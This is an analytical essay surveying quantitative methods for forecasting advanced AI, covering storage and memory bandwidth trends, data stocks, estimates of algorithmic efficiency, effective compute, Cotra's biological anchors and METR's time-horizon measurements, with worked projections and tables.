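| Estimate of one person's memory | Size | Doubling every 2 years from 2016 | Doubling every 5 years from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
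| Landauer | 125 megabytes | Already passed | Already passed |
| 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits | 59 terabytes | 2021 | 2030 |
| Sejnowski | 1 petabyte | 2030 | 2050 |
| Every possible connection | 12.5 exabytes | 2057 | 2118 |

The price of memory chips has followed a similar course. AI Impacts found that a gigabyte of DRAM, the usual working memory, became ten times cheaper every five years on average between 1957 and 2020. From 2010 the decline slowed to a rate at which a tenfold drop would take about 14 years. The memory a dollar buys therefore went from doubling every year and a half to doubling about every four years. Prices rose in 2026 because demand from AI data centres exceeded supply. If a shortage doubles the price, a forecast that starts from that price gives a date one doubling time later, which is about four years on the recent trend. Building that delay into a long forecast would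 be a mistake, since shortages usually end when manufacturers add capacity.

Even so, storage is not much of an obstacle. A petabyte fits on 34 of the 30-terabyte disks, which any company can afford. Sufficient storage is best treated as a necessary condition for a machine with human abilities, and engineers have met it for all but the most extreme estimates. Being unable to store a brain's worth of information would be a reason to rule out early dates. But passing that threshold is little help in predicting when the singularity will come, since home computers passed Landauer's figure in the early 1990s without coming close to human abilities.

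### The world's information and the DNA threshold

Other forecasters add up all the storage in the world. The standard count is Hilbert and López's *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), which covers 60 technologies, including books, vinyl records, hard disks and mobile phones, from 1986 to 2007. To compare paper with disks, Hilbert and López converted everything to optimally compressed bits, roughly the fewest that could hold the same content. They measured capacity rather than original content, so a thousand copies of a film count a thousand times.

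*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) revised the figures slightly. The doubling times below are calculated from the paper's growth rates.

| Capacity | Growth per year, 1986–2007 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, specialised chips | 86% | 1.1 years |
| Computing, general-purpose machines | 61% | 1.5 years |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years |
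| Storage | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Broadcasting | 7% | 10 years |

In those 21 years the world's storage grew about 120-fold, from 2.6 to 309 exabytes (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes), while general-purpose computing grew about 20,000-fold. A threshold 20 doublings away would take 29 years to reach at the growth rate of general-purpose computing and 62 years at that of storage.

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, extended the storage series to about 5 zettabytes (5 × 10^21 bytes) in 2014 and compared it with storage in living things. They assumed that a human brain holds a terabyte, so the world had roughly one brain's worth of storage for each of its 7.2 billion people. If a brain holds only 125 megabytes, as Landauer estimated, the world reached that level before 1986. Sejnowski's estimate of a petabyte would move the date to around 2040, assuming storage kept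 doubling every two and a half years, the rate given in the paper.

Their larger threshold is all the DNA in all the cells on Earth, about 1.3 × 10^37 bytes. They expected digital storage to rival it in about 110 years, or around 2125. Storage would have to double 51 times by then, which requires growth of 38% a year, the top of their range. It would take 135 years at 30%, the bottom of their range, and about 160 at the 25% that Hilbert and López measured up to 2007.

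The DNA total counts every copy, although nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genome. Whether technology has already crossed a threshold can depend on this choice. One genome for each living person comes to 10^19 bytes, and the world's digital storage in 2014 was 500 times that. But Hilbert and López estimate that the DNA in all the cells of a single adult holds about 10^22 bytes, more than the world's digital storage that year.

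The forecast is also doubtful on physical grounds. Storing 1.3 × 10^37 bytes would require about five billion tonnes of silicon, even at one bit per atom. Today's devices use a great many atoms per bit, so the trend would probably break down well before the crossing.

*Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (Lingam, Frank and Balbi, 2023) makes a similar comparison for information sent instead of stored. It estimates that bacteria and other simple cells exchange about 10^24 bits per second, mostly through chemical signals. Internet traffic was 3.8 × 10^14 bits per second in 2017, and if it grows 26% a year, it will overtake the cells around 2113. The estimate assumes that a pair of cells exchanges 10^-4 bits per second, but some experiments cited in the paper found rates a hundred times higher, which would delay the crossing by 20 years.

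Gillings and colleagues think that digital and biological information could merge in an evolutionary transition as important as the arrival of DNA or language. They may be right, but they give no reason to expect this transition when the amount of digital information equals the amount of biological information. Most stored data is inert, and doubling the number of copies of existing videos would not bring superintelligence any closer.

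Data totals are also hard to extrapolate over much shorter periods. In *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, Makarenko (2011) fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to figures for yearly data production from 2006 to 2012, at least the last two of which were projections. Both curves fitted almost perfectly, and he preferred the logistic, which levels off at 13.2 zettabytes a year. For 2020 the logistic gives 12 zettabytes and the exponential gives 64, which is about the total the market-research firm IDC later reported.

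### Capacity and bandwidth

A machine also has to retrieve stored information quickly enough to use it. A 30-terabyte disk takes more than a day to read from end to end, while a person can recall a face in under a second. For this reason, AI chips keep the data they are working on in fast memory close to the processor. The bandwidth of that memory, the number of bytes it delivers per second, matters as much as its capacity.

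Bandwidth has grown far more slowly than processing speed. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that over 20 years the peak speed of AI hardware rose 60,000-fold (doubling every 1.3 years), memory bandwidth 100-fold (every 3.0 years) and the bandwidth of connections between chips 30-fold (every 4.1 years). An older comparison, in *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020), puts annual growth since the 1980s at 60% for computing power and only 7% for memory performance. The 7% probably reflects the delay before data arrives, which is even harder to improve than bandwidth.

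The effect on usable speed is simple to calculate. Write P for a chip's peak speed, B for its memory bandwidth and I for the number of operations it performs on each byte it fetches. Its usable speed is at most the smaller of

P and B × I.

NVIDIA's H100 has a P of about 10^15 operations per second and a B of 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, so it must perform about 300 operations on every byte to reach its peak. When a language model writes for one user, the chip reads all of the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) for each word or piece of a word. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so I is 1 and the chip runs at about 0.3% of its peak.

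A company that serves hundreds of users at once can use each parameter many times per fetch and get much closer to the chip's peak speed. Most brain comparisons involve a machine that imitates one person, which can't reuse parameters this way. For such a machine, projections of peak speed overstate what the chip can do, and the error grows as long as memory bandwidth improves more slowly than peak speed. If reaching the threshold takes ten doublings, a forecast based on peak speed puts it 13 years away, and one based on memory bandwidth puts it 30 years away.

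The gap between memory bandwidth and computing speed has not widened lately. From the H100 to the B300 of 2025, bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, to 8 × 10^12 bytes per second, and 16-bit computing speed rose by about the same factor. Still, *AI+HW 2035* (2026) calls the memory wall "a perennial challenge" and expects that easing it will require chips stacked in three dimensions.

### The stock of human text

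Language models learn mainly from text written by people, and the supply is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at the same pace, the largest would match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. In a 2022 version, they had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They settled on the later date partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved to be good training material and developers can train on the same text several times.

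These dates mark when one trend should slow, not when a singularity would arrive. They matter to any forecaster who assumes that models will keep improving by training on more text. Running out of human-written text would not necessarily stop progress, because developers can also train models on text written by other models, or by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. It is uncertain how far either method can replace human writing.

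At about four bytes per token, the entire stock of human text takes up 1.2 petabytes and fits on forty 30-terabyte disks. Developers will run out of new text long before they run out of space to store it, so growth in storage can't serve as a proxy for growth in available training data.

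## Projecting algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A model's quality depends on the chips, memory and text used to train it, and on how well its developers use them. Algorithmic efficiency, the saving in computation from better methods, has probably grown faster than the processing speed a dollar buys. The two gains multiply, so a forecaster who projects hardware alone will tend to predict too late a date. Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure, though, and published estimates of its growth range from 1.6× to 60× a year.

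### Holding performance fixed

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers pick a level of performance and find how much computation it took to train the first system that reached it. They then look for later systems that reached the same level with less. If the first system took 10^22 FLOP and another took 10^21 three years later, efficiency rose tenfold, or about 2.2× a year.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this method to AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation. Efficiency had therefore doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7× a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

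Efficiency improved at different rates on other tasks. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the computation needed to match ResNet-50, a later image classifier, halved every 17 months. In translation, a new design needed 61 times less computation than one from three years earlier, a gain of 3.9× a year. The Go program AlphaZero needed an eighth of its predecessor's computation after one year. The second version of OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 surpassed the first with a fifth of the computation after three months, which would come to 625× a year if the pace continued. It wouldn't, because a comparison between systems a few months apart mostly reflects how inefficient the earlier one was.

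### Estimates for language models

Few tests of language models stay useful for a decade, so researchers have relied more on statistics. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted the next word in standard samples of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that links a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D. In simplified form it is

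L = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, so that the "effective" N and D grow exponentially even when the real ones stay the same. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two growth rates add up. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, for example, the computation needed for a given error would halve every 8.4 months.

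They found the same halving time, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That halving time corresponds to a little under 3× a year, and 3× became the standard figure.

Anson Ho's 2024 estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that progress might be as much as nine times slower as a result, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Newer data has also widened the estimate's interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

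Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a measure of ability that covers more than word prediction. They combined 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single capability score C for each of 179 models, the same approach that Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. They then related the score to F, the computation used in training:

C = k × ln F + b.

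Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they needed models that differ in computation but have the same b. They had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that improvement with computation alone would mean multiplying F by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, which is their central estimate.

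This figure is sensitive to k because k appears in the exponent. LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 gives 4× a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20×. The range across the three families is 1× to 50×, and the choice of family is based on twelve models.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher returned to the method of holding performance fixed. For each of twelve score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less training computation than any before them. The median slope was 16× a year, and a weighted average gave 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

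The individual slopes ranged from 2× to 30,000×. The steepest line began with xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of computation. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, and Scher agrees that nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. The Dota comparison had the same problem. A critic suspected that Grok 3 and one Llama model accounted for the whole result, but when Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell only to 44×.

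Scher's own estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. In September 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 on the index after 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher used his estimate to predict that, by 29 September 2026, the least training compute needed to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critic considered the method unreliable but made a fairly close prediction of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Checking either prediction requires the 2025 version of the index, because a score of 65 means something else once the mix of benchmarks changes.

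### Why the estimates disagree

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less computation. Forecasting the first superintelligence instead requires knowing how much algorithmic progress improves the most capable models. Unlike the leader, followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leading model's output, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the abilities of a larger one, BERT, with 3% of the training computation. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the computation already used to train BERT.

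For this reason Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models. Scher considers this unprincipled, since developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. He is right if the forecast is about how soon a given capability will spread, but the exclusion makes sense for forecasting when it will first appear.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the test used. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked only at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect later stages, such as training a model to reason step by step before it answers, and Ho puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Part of that gain comes from the extra computation reasoning models use each time they run, which the estimates leave out because they count only training. Developers also train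 their models for popular benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than general ability.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that most of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency came from better training text rather than better algorithms, although he saw signs that new methods were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by taking one published model-building recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, training small models on the combinations, and comparing their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

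Switching from the 2019 text and recipe to those of 2025 improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold in all. That is much less than 12 × 3.7 = 44, so multiplying separately measured improvements overstates the total. Patel and Han suggest that their rate is lower than the usual 3× because their models were small and they left out synthetic data and text from new sources. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well.

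Their result is still a reason for caution about long projections, because most of the collections they tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from filtering a fixed stock of text are limited.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*: the size of an efficiency gain can depend on how much computation a developer uses. They compared small transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that transformers replaced after 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Most of the other improvements they tested each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, whatever the scale.

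Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360× since 2012, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the total could easily be wrong. The finding that the gain grows with scale is better supported, since it already appears within the experiments.

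If they are right, the growth rate of efficiency depends on which model the forecaster uses as the baseline. Suppose developers keep training larger and larger transformers of one fixed modern type. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The rise relative to the LSTM requires no new invention, because using more computation widens the gap between the old design and the new.

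| Study | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Word prediction, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–57× | 2–200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | |
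| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 recipes and text | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |

Several estimates fall near 3× a year, but their agreement is weak confirmation of that rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three of them, with halving times of six to eight months, and concludes that they describe three different things. One of the three describes the cost of running models, not training them.

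Ho's best guess is 10× a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He is suspicious of this figure because it implies that DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs are not very different. For the first arrival of a new capability, 3× to 6× a year seems a better starting point than the catch-up figures, but forecasters should also run the calculation with 2× and 10×.

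### Effective compute

Effective compute is the physical computation used in training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, so a figure for it can't be interpreted without that year. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP today and methods are 100 times as efficient as in 2020, the effective compute is 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is how much a developer using 2020 methods would have needed to train an equally good model.

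Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that physical compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023 and that better methods contributed another factor of 22,000, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. They cautioned that the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, because no pair of models in their data showed an efficiency gain of even 10,000×.

For a projection, it helps to split physical computation into the money spent and the computation each dollar buys. Effective compute is then a product of three quantities, and each year it grows by a factor of

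s × h × a,

where s is the yearly growth factor of spending, h that of computation per dollar and a that of algorithmic efficiency. Taking logarithms to base 10 turns the product into a sum, log s + log h + log a, which is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year. Dividing the orders of magnitude still needed by this sum gives the number of years.

Suppose that spending grows 1.9-fold a year, as the cost of the leading clusters did up to 2025, that computation per dollar doubles every two years (h = 1.41), and that efficiency improves 3-fold a year. The base-10 logarithms of these annual growth factors sum to 0.28 + 0.15 + 0.48 = 0.91, so effective compute grows about eightfold a year. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow by six orders of magnitude at different rates of efficiency growth.

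| Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency alone | With cheaper hardware | With cheaper hardware and growing spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 30.6 years | 17.3 years | 9.6 years |
| 3× | 12.6 years | 9.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 6× | 7.7 years | 6.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 16× | 5.0 years | 4.4 years | 3.7 years |

Raising the assumed growth in algorithmic efficiency from 3× to 16× a year brings the crossing forward by about three years if spending keeps growing, and by more than five if it stays flat. Slower growth in efficiency also requires larger budgets. Spending must grow 70-fold for effective compute to gain six orders of magnitude at 3× a year, compared with about tenfold at 16×.

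Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the three factors aren't independent, although the table treats them as if they were. In their comparison with LSTMs, efficiency grew 63% a year while the computation used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, roughly as if efficiency rose with the cube root of computation. If spending stopped growing, this part of the efficiency gain would also slow, and the second column of years would be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* similarly reports that researchers needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate the biggest past advances.

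Forecasters must also decide whether a rate of algorithmic progress measured in one field applies to another. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from the rate for computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5×) a year, and multiplies it by an adjustable factor before applying it to transformative systems.

Forecasts based on effective compute need a threshold, and the units don't determine where it should be. One method infers the threshold from what present systems can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses measurements of software tasks to estimate how much effective compute would produce an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep for coding than its human engineers. The older method bases the threshold on biology.

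### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Her metric was the training computation a developer could afford. She based several possible thresholds on biological quantities, which she called anchors, and weighted each anchor by how likely she thought it was to be the right guide.

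The lowest anchor is a human lifetime. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the figure Carlsmith considered probably enough, performs 10^24 operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The highest anchor is evolution. Cotra added up the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems and got about 10^41 FLOP, which is 17 orders of magnitude more than the lifetime anchor.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Weight |
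|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network about as powerful as a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after much longer periods, up to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
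| Evolution | What the nervous systems of all our ancestors computed | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these would be enough.

The three neural-network anchors carry almost two thirds of the weight, and they rely more on machine learning than on biology. Cotra used the brain only to set the size of the network. She then used scaling laws to estimate how many examples a network of that size needs, and multiplied that number by the horizon, which is how long the system must act before it can tell whether it did well. A system that learns from day-long tasks needs 1,440 times as much computation as one that learns from the same number of one-minute tasks, so her uncertainty about the horizon accounts for much of the spread in her dates.

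The model then works like the table of crossing times above. For each future year, Cotra projected how much a developer would be willing to spend, how much computation the money would buy and how much algorithmic progress would have lowered each threshold. She calculated the probability that the affordable computation exceeded the threshold under each anchor, then averaged these probabilities using the weights. The median was about 2050. *My timelines are now roughly similar on the object level* reports that the model gave only 5% by 2028 and 11% by 2032. These are dates at which a developer could afford the training run, so the system would come somewhat later.

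In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) revised her probabilities of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and seen AI improve faster than she expected. On these figures, the probability rises by nearly four percentage points a year in the late 2030s but by only one a year in the 2040s. Forecasts based on compute often show this kind of slowdown, because spending can't grow faster than the economy for long.

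Cotra's weakest input was probably algorithmic efficiency. She assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed about every two and a half years, whereas Hernandez and Brown had measured a halving every 16 months for images. Over 20 years, her assumption gives a 256-fold gain, while halving every eight months gives a billionfold gain. The difference is 6.6 orders of magnitude, more than a third of the distance between her lowest and highest anchors. Ho cites an argument that this error alone may have made her median more than a decade too late.

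Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* similarly concludes that most of her disputed assumptions have held up, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and was about twenty years too late. The event hasn't happened, so this compares her forecast only with newer forecasts. It shows that opinion has moved, but not yet that she was wrong.

The main objection to the model is to its anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. Aeroplanes and birds of the same weight both fly, but they don't necessarily need the same amount of energy. Someone who found a much better design than the brain could build human-level AI with far less than 10^24 FLOP, while someone without the right design could fail even with far more. Astral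 Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews the dispute.

A reader's comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* describes one such difference. An animal that needs twice as much experience may have to live twice as long, which is a large disadvantage, while a developer can collect more data much more easily. Evolution and developers would therefore balance network size against the amount of experience or data differently, and a brain-sized network may be the wrong target.

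Cotra's model partly allows for this by spreading the weight over anchors based on very different views of how machines relate to biology, and by lowering every threshold as methods improve. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation that commissioned the work, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits. Evolution found general intelligence by blind trial and error, so developers who search at least as well should need no more than 10^41 FLOP.

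The lower limit is not much help, because leading training runs had reached about 10^25 FLOP by 2024, ten times the lifetime anchor, without an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. That is consistent with the 5% that Cotra gave the lifetime anchor. The date for reaching the upper limit depends almost entirely on algorithmic efficiency. If spending stays at its 2024 level and computation per dollar doubles every two years, an efficiency gain of 3× a year raises effective compute from 10^25 to 10^41 FLOP by about 2050. With Cotra's original rate, it gets there in about 2083. The earlier date requires methods to become more than a trillion times as efficient, and no one has directly observed a gain close to that size.

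## Projecting what software can do

Forecasters can measure what AI systems do instead of estimating how much computation an ability takes. Test results reflect the combined effect of better chips, training text and methods, so forecasters don't have to measure each one separately and multiply. The drawback is that the record is short, as the best-known series for language models begins in 2019, while Moravec's chart of computing power per dollar begins in 1900.

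The simplest measure of ability is the percentage of questions a model gets right on a benchmark, but it is a poor metric for projection because it stops at 100%. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on a corrected version of the set. A straight line through the two scores rises 80 percentage points a year and reaches 178% in September 2027.

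Projecting the odds of a correct answer only postpones the difficulty. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 98% means odds of 49 to 1. Odds have no upper limit, but the corrected set has 43 problems. A model that misses one has odds of 42 to 1, and a model that misses none has infinite odds, so the end of the trend depends on a single problem.

Scores can also depend on the software that connects a model to the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with software unavailable to rival developers and 62.7% with a neutral version. A forecaster who mixed the two kinds of score could mistake a change in software for an improvement in the model.

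### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, replaced the percentage with a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The resulting chart became very influential. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's test the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

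METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid skilled professionals to attempt them while being timed. The shortest tasks take about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a financial testing tool run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary mean. Where METR had no usable times, an expert estimated the length.

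Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. To turn these results into a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve for each model. Write p for the model's chance of success on a task of length t. The curve assumes that

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β,

where h and β are numbers fitted to that model's results. The left side is the odds of success. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The exponent β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

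Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes its β about 0.6. This shallow curve implies that the model would complete a fifth of tasks lasting 120 hours, though the suite contains nothing close to that length. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.6 the ratio is a tenth.

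The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is the time people take to do the task, and AI systems usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the rate on individual tasks can vary widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the original tasks was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

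In the last step METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂ h = a + y/D,

where y is the release date, a is a constant and D is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The release dates play no part in calculating the horizons, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth.

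### Doubling times by window

METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time now depends heavily on where the data start. It is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Part of the recent speed comes from the new tasks. On the old set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR had no strict rule for selecting tasks, so the change shows how much the trend depends on METR's choice of tasks. The 196-day figure didn't change, but METR reused the old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

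In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the curve fits, which Alexander Barry explained in a note for METR (2026). The fitting procedure penalized large values of β, which made every curve too shallow and the 50% horizons of the strongest models too long. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is a third of a doubling, so it delays a projected date by one or two months. The January doubling times predate the correction, and the ones for recent windows are probably slightly too short.

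The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but no task in the set used to measure it takes longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, there is little data left for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

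In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

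This allows a rough check on the three windows. GPT-6 Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, a doubling time of 196 days gives 25 hours by then, 131 days gives 37 and 89 days gives 62. A work week is about 40 hours, so the 131-day rate comes closest. The evidence is weak, because the two models were tested on different tasks, and a change of tasks has previously shifted individual horizons by half. Still, it favours a doubling time of around four months over either extreme.

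### From twelve hours to a work-year

Suppose a forecaster defines the singularity as an intelligence explosion, and thinks AI could take over its own development once it can finish projects that take a skilled person a year. At 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, that threshold is 2,000 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, so the threshold is 167 times higher, or 7.4 doublings away. If the forecaster requires 80% success, the starting point is 70 minutes and the threshold is 10.7 doublings away. Kwa and colleagues found a similar trend for the 80% horizon, so the table uses the same doubling times for both.

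| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Early 2030 | Late 2031 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | Autumn 2028 | End of 2029 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Late 2027 | Autumn 2028 |

The choice of window moves the projected date for 50% success by more than two years. Requiring 80% success adds between 10 and 22 months. A projection that starts instead from GPT-6 Astra's work week in September 2026, with a doubling every 3.6 months, puts the date for 50% success in spring 2028.

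Even 80% may be too lenient. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa observed that some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. The fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 a 98% horizon of about one minute, but that figure comes more from the formula than from measurement. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

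The same trend has already produced very different dates. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Projecting from Opus 4.6 with the three doubling times gives dates between January 2027 and February 2028. The horizons of later models grew faster than the seven-month trend implied, which changed both the starting point and the slope.

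The 2,000-hour threshold is also almost 70 times as long as the longest task in the set used to measure Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, and it isn't clear what a horizon of that length would mean. Every task in that set is self-contained, whereas month-long projects usually involve other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. He concludes that the question has no right answer, because METR's tasks involved no interaction with a person. A forecaster who uses this threshold has to choose an interpretation, and the meaning of the forecast date depends on that choice.

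### How firm the horizons are

Horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. On the first set of tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On the larger set, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12 hours. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

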